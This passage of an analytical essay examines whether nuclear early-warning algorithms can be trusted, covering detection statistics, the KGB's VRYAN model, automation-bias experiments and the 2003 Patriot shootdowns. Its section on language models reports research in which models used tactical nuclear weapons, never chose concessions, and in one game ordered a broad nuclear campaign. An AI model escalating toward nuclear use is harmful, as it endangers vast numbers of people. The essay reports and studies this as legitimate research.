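If a warning algorithm's detection rate were 95%, its chance of detecting a simulated attack in every one of 59 independent trials would be just under 5%, and at any lower rate the chance would be smaller. A perfect run therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Fifty-eight trials would not quite be enough, because the chance of a perfect run would be 5.1%.

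If the algorithm missed one attack, the developers would need 93 trials to support the same claim. To support a detection rate of 99%, they would need 299 successes in a row, and for 99.9% they would need 2,995. A computer could run any of these sets of trials quickly.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and a fair sample of the attacks the algorithm might face. Fifty-nine small variations on one script would be closer to a single trial. The second assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose only 70% of the attacks an enemy might launch resemble the ones in the trials. With nothing known about the other 30%, the trials would support an overall detection rate of only 0.70 × 95%, or 66.5%. More simulated attacks, however many, would make the 95% more exact but would not show whether the 70% was right.

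Developers can measure false alarms much more directly. They can connect the algorithm to the live sensors, make sure nobody acts on its output, and count how often it reports an attack. If it ran for three years without a false alarm, they could be 95% confident that the rate was no more than about one a year. To be equally confident that the rate was no more than one in ten years, they would need about thirty years without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying old recordings, provided the older sensors were similar enough.

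In terms of Bayes's rule, developers can learn how often harmless events produce a given alarm, but not how often a real attack would. Most detectors report an attack when the evidence reaches a set threshold. Each time developers raised this threshold to tune the algorithm, they would see fewer false alarms, but they would have no data to show any increase in missed attacks.

### The KGB's forecasting computer

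Most information about the KGB's computer model comes from American intelligence reports of the 1980s. Some of their sources are still secret, so the figures may be less reliable than they look. The KGB reportedly developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its name, VRYAN, was an acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

About 200 employees supplied the model with data on some 40,000 military, political and economic factors, each with its own weight. The program combined them into one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 percent, though they would have preferred 70. They regarded 40 percent as the critical level. By 1984 the number had fallen to 45 percent.

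The model compared the strength of two countries. To predict from this what one of them would do, its designers assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. Like the people who guessed Julie's grades from her early reading, they had answered an easier question than the one they faced. The one period that tested this assumption also gave evidence against it. For four years after 1945 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none, and the Americans did not attack.

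The designers had reportedly picked factors that they believed had decided the Second World War. In effect, they had programmed a historical analogy into the computer, and the leaders who received its monthly reports could not easily challenge it. Nearly all of those leaders had trained as engineers, so a precise number may have impressed them. It is unclear how much the computer's output influenced them, and there is no evidence that they tied any war plan to it.

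The KGB also sent its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes this effort, Operation RYaN, using the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In February 1983, KGB headquarters told its London office to check how much blood the blood banks held and to watch the heads of churches and banks. By May 1986, the KGB had a catalog of 292 indicators, and the Stasi reported that it could at least partly monitor 226 of them.

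Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, so an algorithm that used their reports would have learned as much about Moscow's fears as about NATO.

Jones thinks the full catalog makes the operation look more rational than earlier accounts did. For example, the watchers knew about the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, and knowing where those aircraft were would be useful. But several indicators would also appear in an exercise. In the fall of 1983 the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe for NATO maneuvers. These included Able Archer 83, in which officers put on protective gear and practiced a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. A sign is hardly evidence of war if exercises produce it about as often as preparations for war do.

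Some of those involved had doubts. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, warned that Soviet plans for computers might never be carried out. He also wanted constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, worried about being deceived by the indicators. Yet the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, when relations with the United States were far better. A month without an attack could not show that the system was wrong, because the attack might still have been coming.

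### Language models in simulated crises

Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take in far more than the KGB's 40,000 factors. They can process news, diplomatic messages and military doctrine, and generate explanations of their answers in plain English. Researchers have begun to test how they behave in simulated nuclear crises.

Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

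| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so the 7% is a single case. The two cases for GPT-5.2 were simulated accidents, in which the game replaced the model's chosen action with a more extreme one. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

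The models' predictions are more relevant to warning than their attacks, because predicting required a model to work out what its opponent was about to do. The models did this fairly well in games without a deadline but sometimes failed badly in games with one. In one game with a deadline, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats and predicted a large conventional mobilization. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a broad nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

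Gemini based its prediction on 18 turns without a nuclear attack, and it was wrong on the turn when one came. A warning algorithm trained on decades of false alarms could fail in the same way. The evidence is limited because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, and Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger but simpler test. They took 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country in the leader's role and added sentences to some versions. They put each of the 9,514 resulting questions to eight models five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

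The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on most models.

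The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This weakens the case for using a language model as a judge, because consistency is the main advantage that Kahneman and Klein found in algorithms.

Part of the inconsistency came from the researchers' setup, which shuffled the options on every run and allowed some randomness in the answers. A developer could reduce that randomness to make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, giving the same answer in all five runs 72% of the time, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

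Results also vary between studies. Jensen's models chose nuclear options least often for the United States, but *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models were especially aggressive when they played that country. The earlier study used older models and covered more than nuclear crises, which could explain the difference. Developers replace these models often, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

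None of these studies shows that a language model can tell whether a warning is real. Jensen and colleagues say that their scenarios have no correct answers, and they asked what a country should do, not whether an attack was under way. Payne could check his models' predictions, but only against the moves of other language models. Learning to predict GPT-5.2 perfectly would teach a model nothing about the Russian General Staff. When models in Jensen's study explained their advice to China, a quarter of the answers that the researchers examined in detail mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Those answers relied on published doctrine, as Petrov did when he doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles, and such reasoning depends on whether the doctrine is true.

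A war game called *Age of LLM* (2026) came closest to testing a response to a warning. It included an early-warning signal for a nuclear launch, but a player could receive it only while an enemy missile silo was in view. In the 46 matches that ended with a nuclear launch, the signal never went off, and the losing model never launched anything. The researchers suggest testing whether the signal would lead models to strike back. To make that a test of judgment, they would have to add false alarms and decide how often they occur and how closely they resemble a real launch.

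## How much to trust a machine assessment that has no record

If a program reports an attack, the officer reading the report has to decide how much to rely on it. Calibrated trust means relying on a machine to a degree that matches how often it is right. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes calibrated trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. That expectation is hard to justify in nuclear warning.

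### How people learn to trust a machine

People usually learn how much to trust a machine by watching it succeed and fail. An officer whose computer projects where missiles will land finds out within half an hour whether each projection was right. After a few hundred launches, the officer knows that early projections can be badly wrong and that later ones are much more accurate. One night in 1980, for example, an early projection of the landing area included part of Oregon.

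*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) distinguishes trust, which comes from experience, from confidence, which comes from faith in the programmers, the testers and the evaluation process. When people lack that experience, they rely on other people's testing.

Ten years of correct "no attack" reports would be no evidence that a program can detect a nuclear attack, because a program that always reported "no attack" would have the same record.

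The record shows that false alarms are uncommon, but this is of limited help in judging whether an alarm is true. After ten years without a false alarm, developers could be 95% confident only that the rate was at most about 0.3 a year. At that rate, and with the made-up 0.1% annual chance of attack from earlier examples, the program's first report of an attack would have about a 0.3% chance of being true, even if it detected every attack. Officers could be 95% confident that its first alarm in a calm year was more likely true than false only after about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

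With the same ten-year record, an alarm in a crisis month with a 5% chance of attack would have about a 67% chance of being real. A quiet record therefore gives some reason to trust an alarm in a crisis, provided that the program can detect an attack and that crises do not make faults more common.

Years of good performance may also make people check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people over-relied on automation more often when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning program that was right every day for ten years would be close to the worst case for over-reliance.

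### A display that reads "95% confidence"

After an alarm, a program might examine further evidence and display "nuclear attack: 95% confidence". When a weather forecaster gives a 95% chance of rain, anyone can collect the days with that forecast and count how many were wet. Nobody can do this for the warning program, because no nuclear alert has ever been real. If the program has shown 95% for a live signal before, it was wrong, and if it hasn't, the figure has no record to check.

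The 95% must therefore come from tests. Suppose developers tested the program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and this reading appeared in 38% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless events. Then 38 of every 40 such readings came from attacks, or 95%. But that percentage is right only where half of all events are attacks. The tests themselves provide only a likelihood ratio of 38/2, or 19.

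In the earlier examples, an alarm had a 0.1% chance of being real in a calm year and a 37.5% chance in a crisis month. The table shows how the program's reading changes those chances, and how the results differ if the program's tests were unrealistic.

| How often the reading appears | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, calm year | Chance of attack, crisis month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% of attacks and 2% of harmless events, as in the tests | 19 | 1.9% | 92% |
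| Only 4% of attacks, because real ones differ from the simulations | 2 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 19% of harmless events, because real faults fool the program more often | 2 | 0.2% | 55% |

So the same "95%" could mean anything from 0.2% to 92%. Running the program on live sensors would show developers whether the third row applied, but not whether the second did. The calculation also assumes that the program used different evidence from what set off the alarm. If it reprocessed the same satellite data, its reading would add less.

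Many people would not make these corrections. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes how overconfident people neglect the prior probability. A percentage on a screen makes this easy because it looks like the final answer. A display that showed "19 times as common in our simulated attacks as in harmless events" would be harder to misread.

### When people follow a machine and when they ignore it

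Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. It could lead a warning crew to miss an attack because the machine gave no alert, or to report an attack that isn't happening because the machine gave a false alert.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka describes how 80 students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

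When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, although they had accurate instruments in front of them.

These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

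Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. A machine can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at the cases it gets wrong, and in nuclear warning a single case could matter more than all the others.

Horowitz and Kahn later studied the problem in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an airplane was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

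People with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on its advice most, changing their answers about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who had identified every airplane correctly in practice switched about 20% of the time when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested, and 16% when they described it as still in testing. Those who had done badly in practice switched about equally often with both descriptions.

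This result is worrying for nuclear warning, where nobody has had practice recognizing a real attack. If it carries over, officers would be least able to tell a well-tested program from a poorly tested one when judging whether an attack is real, which is when they most need to.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey. After statistical adjustments, cadets had about an 8% chance of following the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds, and civilians about 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, human or AI, as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

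Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, and the cadets were better at identifying airplanes (77% correct in practice, compared with 52%), although the researchers adjusted for that difference in accuracy. The cadets were future officers and had no experience of a warning post.

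The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, but that figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets should have received advice in about 524 of those rounds. The study's count of 516 is close to that, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice.

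Better evidence that military personnel can distrust a machine comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap was especially large when many civilians might die, and more detailed information removed it. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

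A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. Reports from the war in Gaza had described operators approving a machine's targets in as little as 20 seconds. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong.)

The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Skitka's students were busy with another task and had no reason to form an opinion before the aid gave its instruction, while the cadets had already answered. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to kill people, which may have made them more cautious about a machine's advice. A nuclear warning would combine the time pressure of Skitka's experiment with far higher stakes than the Israeli one, so it is hard to predict which way officers would err.

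In 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI for strategic decisions more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. These preferences are sensible, but asking officers for their opinions would not settle how much to trust a machine assessment that has no record. Skitka's students also had sensible opinions about their aid and still followed it.

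### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the battery had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defense. Another Patriot battery later shot down a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

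The first classification also implied that the crew were the target and had very little time. A machine's report of a nuclear attack would have much the same effect on a warning crew and a president, because the report itself would be a reason not to wait and check it.

The Army had also prepared the crews to believe such a report. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the batteries went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks that would require largely automatic reactions. A Pentagon advisory board found that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. But the Patriots shot down only eight Iraqi missiles, possibly nine, while the sky was full of allied aircraft. The settings were based on a wrong expectation, which the crews could not easily correct in a few seconds.

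Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defense branch, was concerned about Patriot crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". "Unwarranted" is a little harsh, because the crews' instructors had told them to trust the software. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases in which flaws in how the military develops and buys software contributed to accidents or their prevention. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a report by the Army psychologist John Hawley, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures.

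The right remedy depends on the explanation. Warning crews about automation bias would do little good if their procedures still called for trusting the machine. A general instruction to distrust machines would not have been safe either, because the Vincennes crew had made the opposite mistake of going against correct data from their own ship.

### Whose judgment should prevail?

Supporters of using AI in warning can point to human weaknesses that a program does not share. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that repetitive nuclear duties can make people less vigilant, and that most pilot accidents in simulators happen between three and five in the morning. A program can compare all the sensors with one another equally well at any hour.

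A machine assessment might also leave more time to decide. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war against Iran, US Central Command used an AI-enabled system called Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, as before. An earlier trial with Maven used twenty people for targeting work that had once needed more than two thousand.

The possible gain in nuclear warning is much smaller. A program can shorten the time people take to compare reports, but not the wait for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon. In Blair's timetable, crews already report four minutes after launch. Saving two of those minutes would give the president nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven, which is useful only if nobody then expects a faster decision.

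Critics reply that inexperienced users have no basis for overruling the machine. Petrov had helped install the system whose warning he doubted. A future officer might understand neither the program nor what a nuclear attack looks like, and so would be poorly placed to doubt a warning.

But that officer would have no better basis for believing the program. Overruling it also does not always take expertise in recognizing attacks. The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of June 1980 only had to see that the sensors showed no missiles. An officer could reject a program's conclusion in the same way, by finding evidence that it had left out or processed incorrectly.

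When a program has tracked thousands of launches, officers should largely defer to it about where a missile is going and need a specific reason to disagree. They should defer much less to its conclusion that the launch is a nuclear attack, because that conclusion rests on simulations and assumptions about the enemy. If they cannot confirm it, they should report it as unconfirmed rather than treat the machine's number as decisive.

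### What might help

Designers could show officers the raw evidence beside the program's conclusion. More detail removed the Israeli participants' preference for human sources, and according to the study's abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But making people readier to act on a machine's advice helps only when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are simplistic or demand too much thought can increase misplaced trust. Displaying the evidence would not be enough, since Skitka's students already had accurate gauges in view. Officers would also need a procedure that made them look at it, such as reporting what each sensor shows before they report the program's conclusion.

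The display could also show the limits of the program's testing. Cadets responded to a one-line description of how well their adviser had been tested, which suggests that officers might use this information. The wording would have to make clear what kind of test was done. "Never tested on a real nuclear attack" would be more useful than "extensively tested", even though the latter would be true of a program that had passed a million simulated attacks.

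Officers could also record their own assessment before they see the machine's. A few words would be enough, such as "one radar track, no satellite detection, probably a fault". If officers see the machine's answer first, they may just repeat it, and their agreement would not be independent evidence. Participants in the airplane experiments answered before seeing the advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much this order helps. Recording an assessment would also take time, and officers might defend a poor first answer because they had committed themselves to it.

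Trainers could put errors into the program's output during exercises. Officers would see it fail and get used to checking it, which fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about automation of varying accuracy. Trainers would have to keep these errors off the live screens, and they could include only errors they had thought of. Officers might learn to catch errors with a known right answer, such as a wrong flight path or a repeated sensor reading, without learning how the program would misjudge a real attack.

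In Skitka's second experiment, which used 144 students working alone or in pairs, some obvious precautions did not reduce errors: a second crew member, an instruction that students must verify the aid's directions, and the word "verify" on the screen. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events when the aid was silent.

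The participants were students, not professional officers, and the second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, so this result does not discredit two-person rules in nuclear forces. It is a reason to give the second person separate evidence and a separate task, since two people reading the same display can both accept its mistake.

### What human control would require

In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defense authorization act that became law the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

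These commitments rightly rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself. But the joint statement concerns the decision to launch, and the principle named in the law concerns carrying it out. Neither specifies how much of the warning a machine may assess beforehand. The separate US policy of keeping a human "in the loop" also covers actions that inform the president, but it does not specify what that human must be able to do.

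The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls for training that lets people understand a system's limits and reduces automation bias. Such training could teach an officer that a program has never been tested on a real nuclear attack, but not how the program would perform in one.

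The Army had given the Patriot's human crews a part in the decision to fire, but that was little protection when they had seconds to act and had learned to trust the classification. A president who ordered a launch because a display showed 95% would likewise satisfy the promises of human control. The president's judgment would add something only if someone on the call had evidence that did not come from the program, enough time to examine it, and permission to say that the machine might be wrong.
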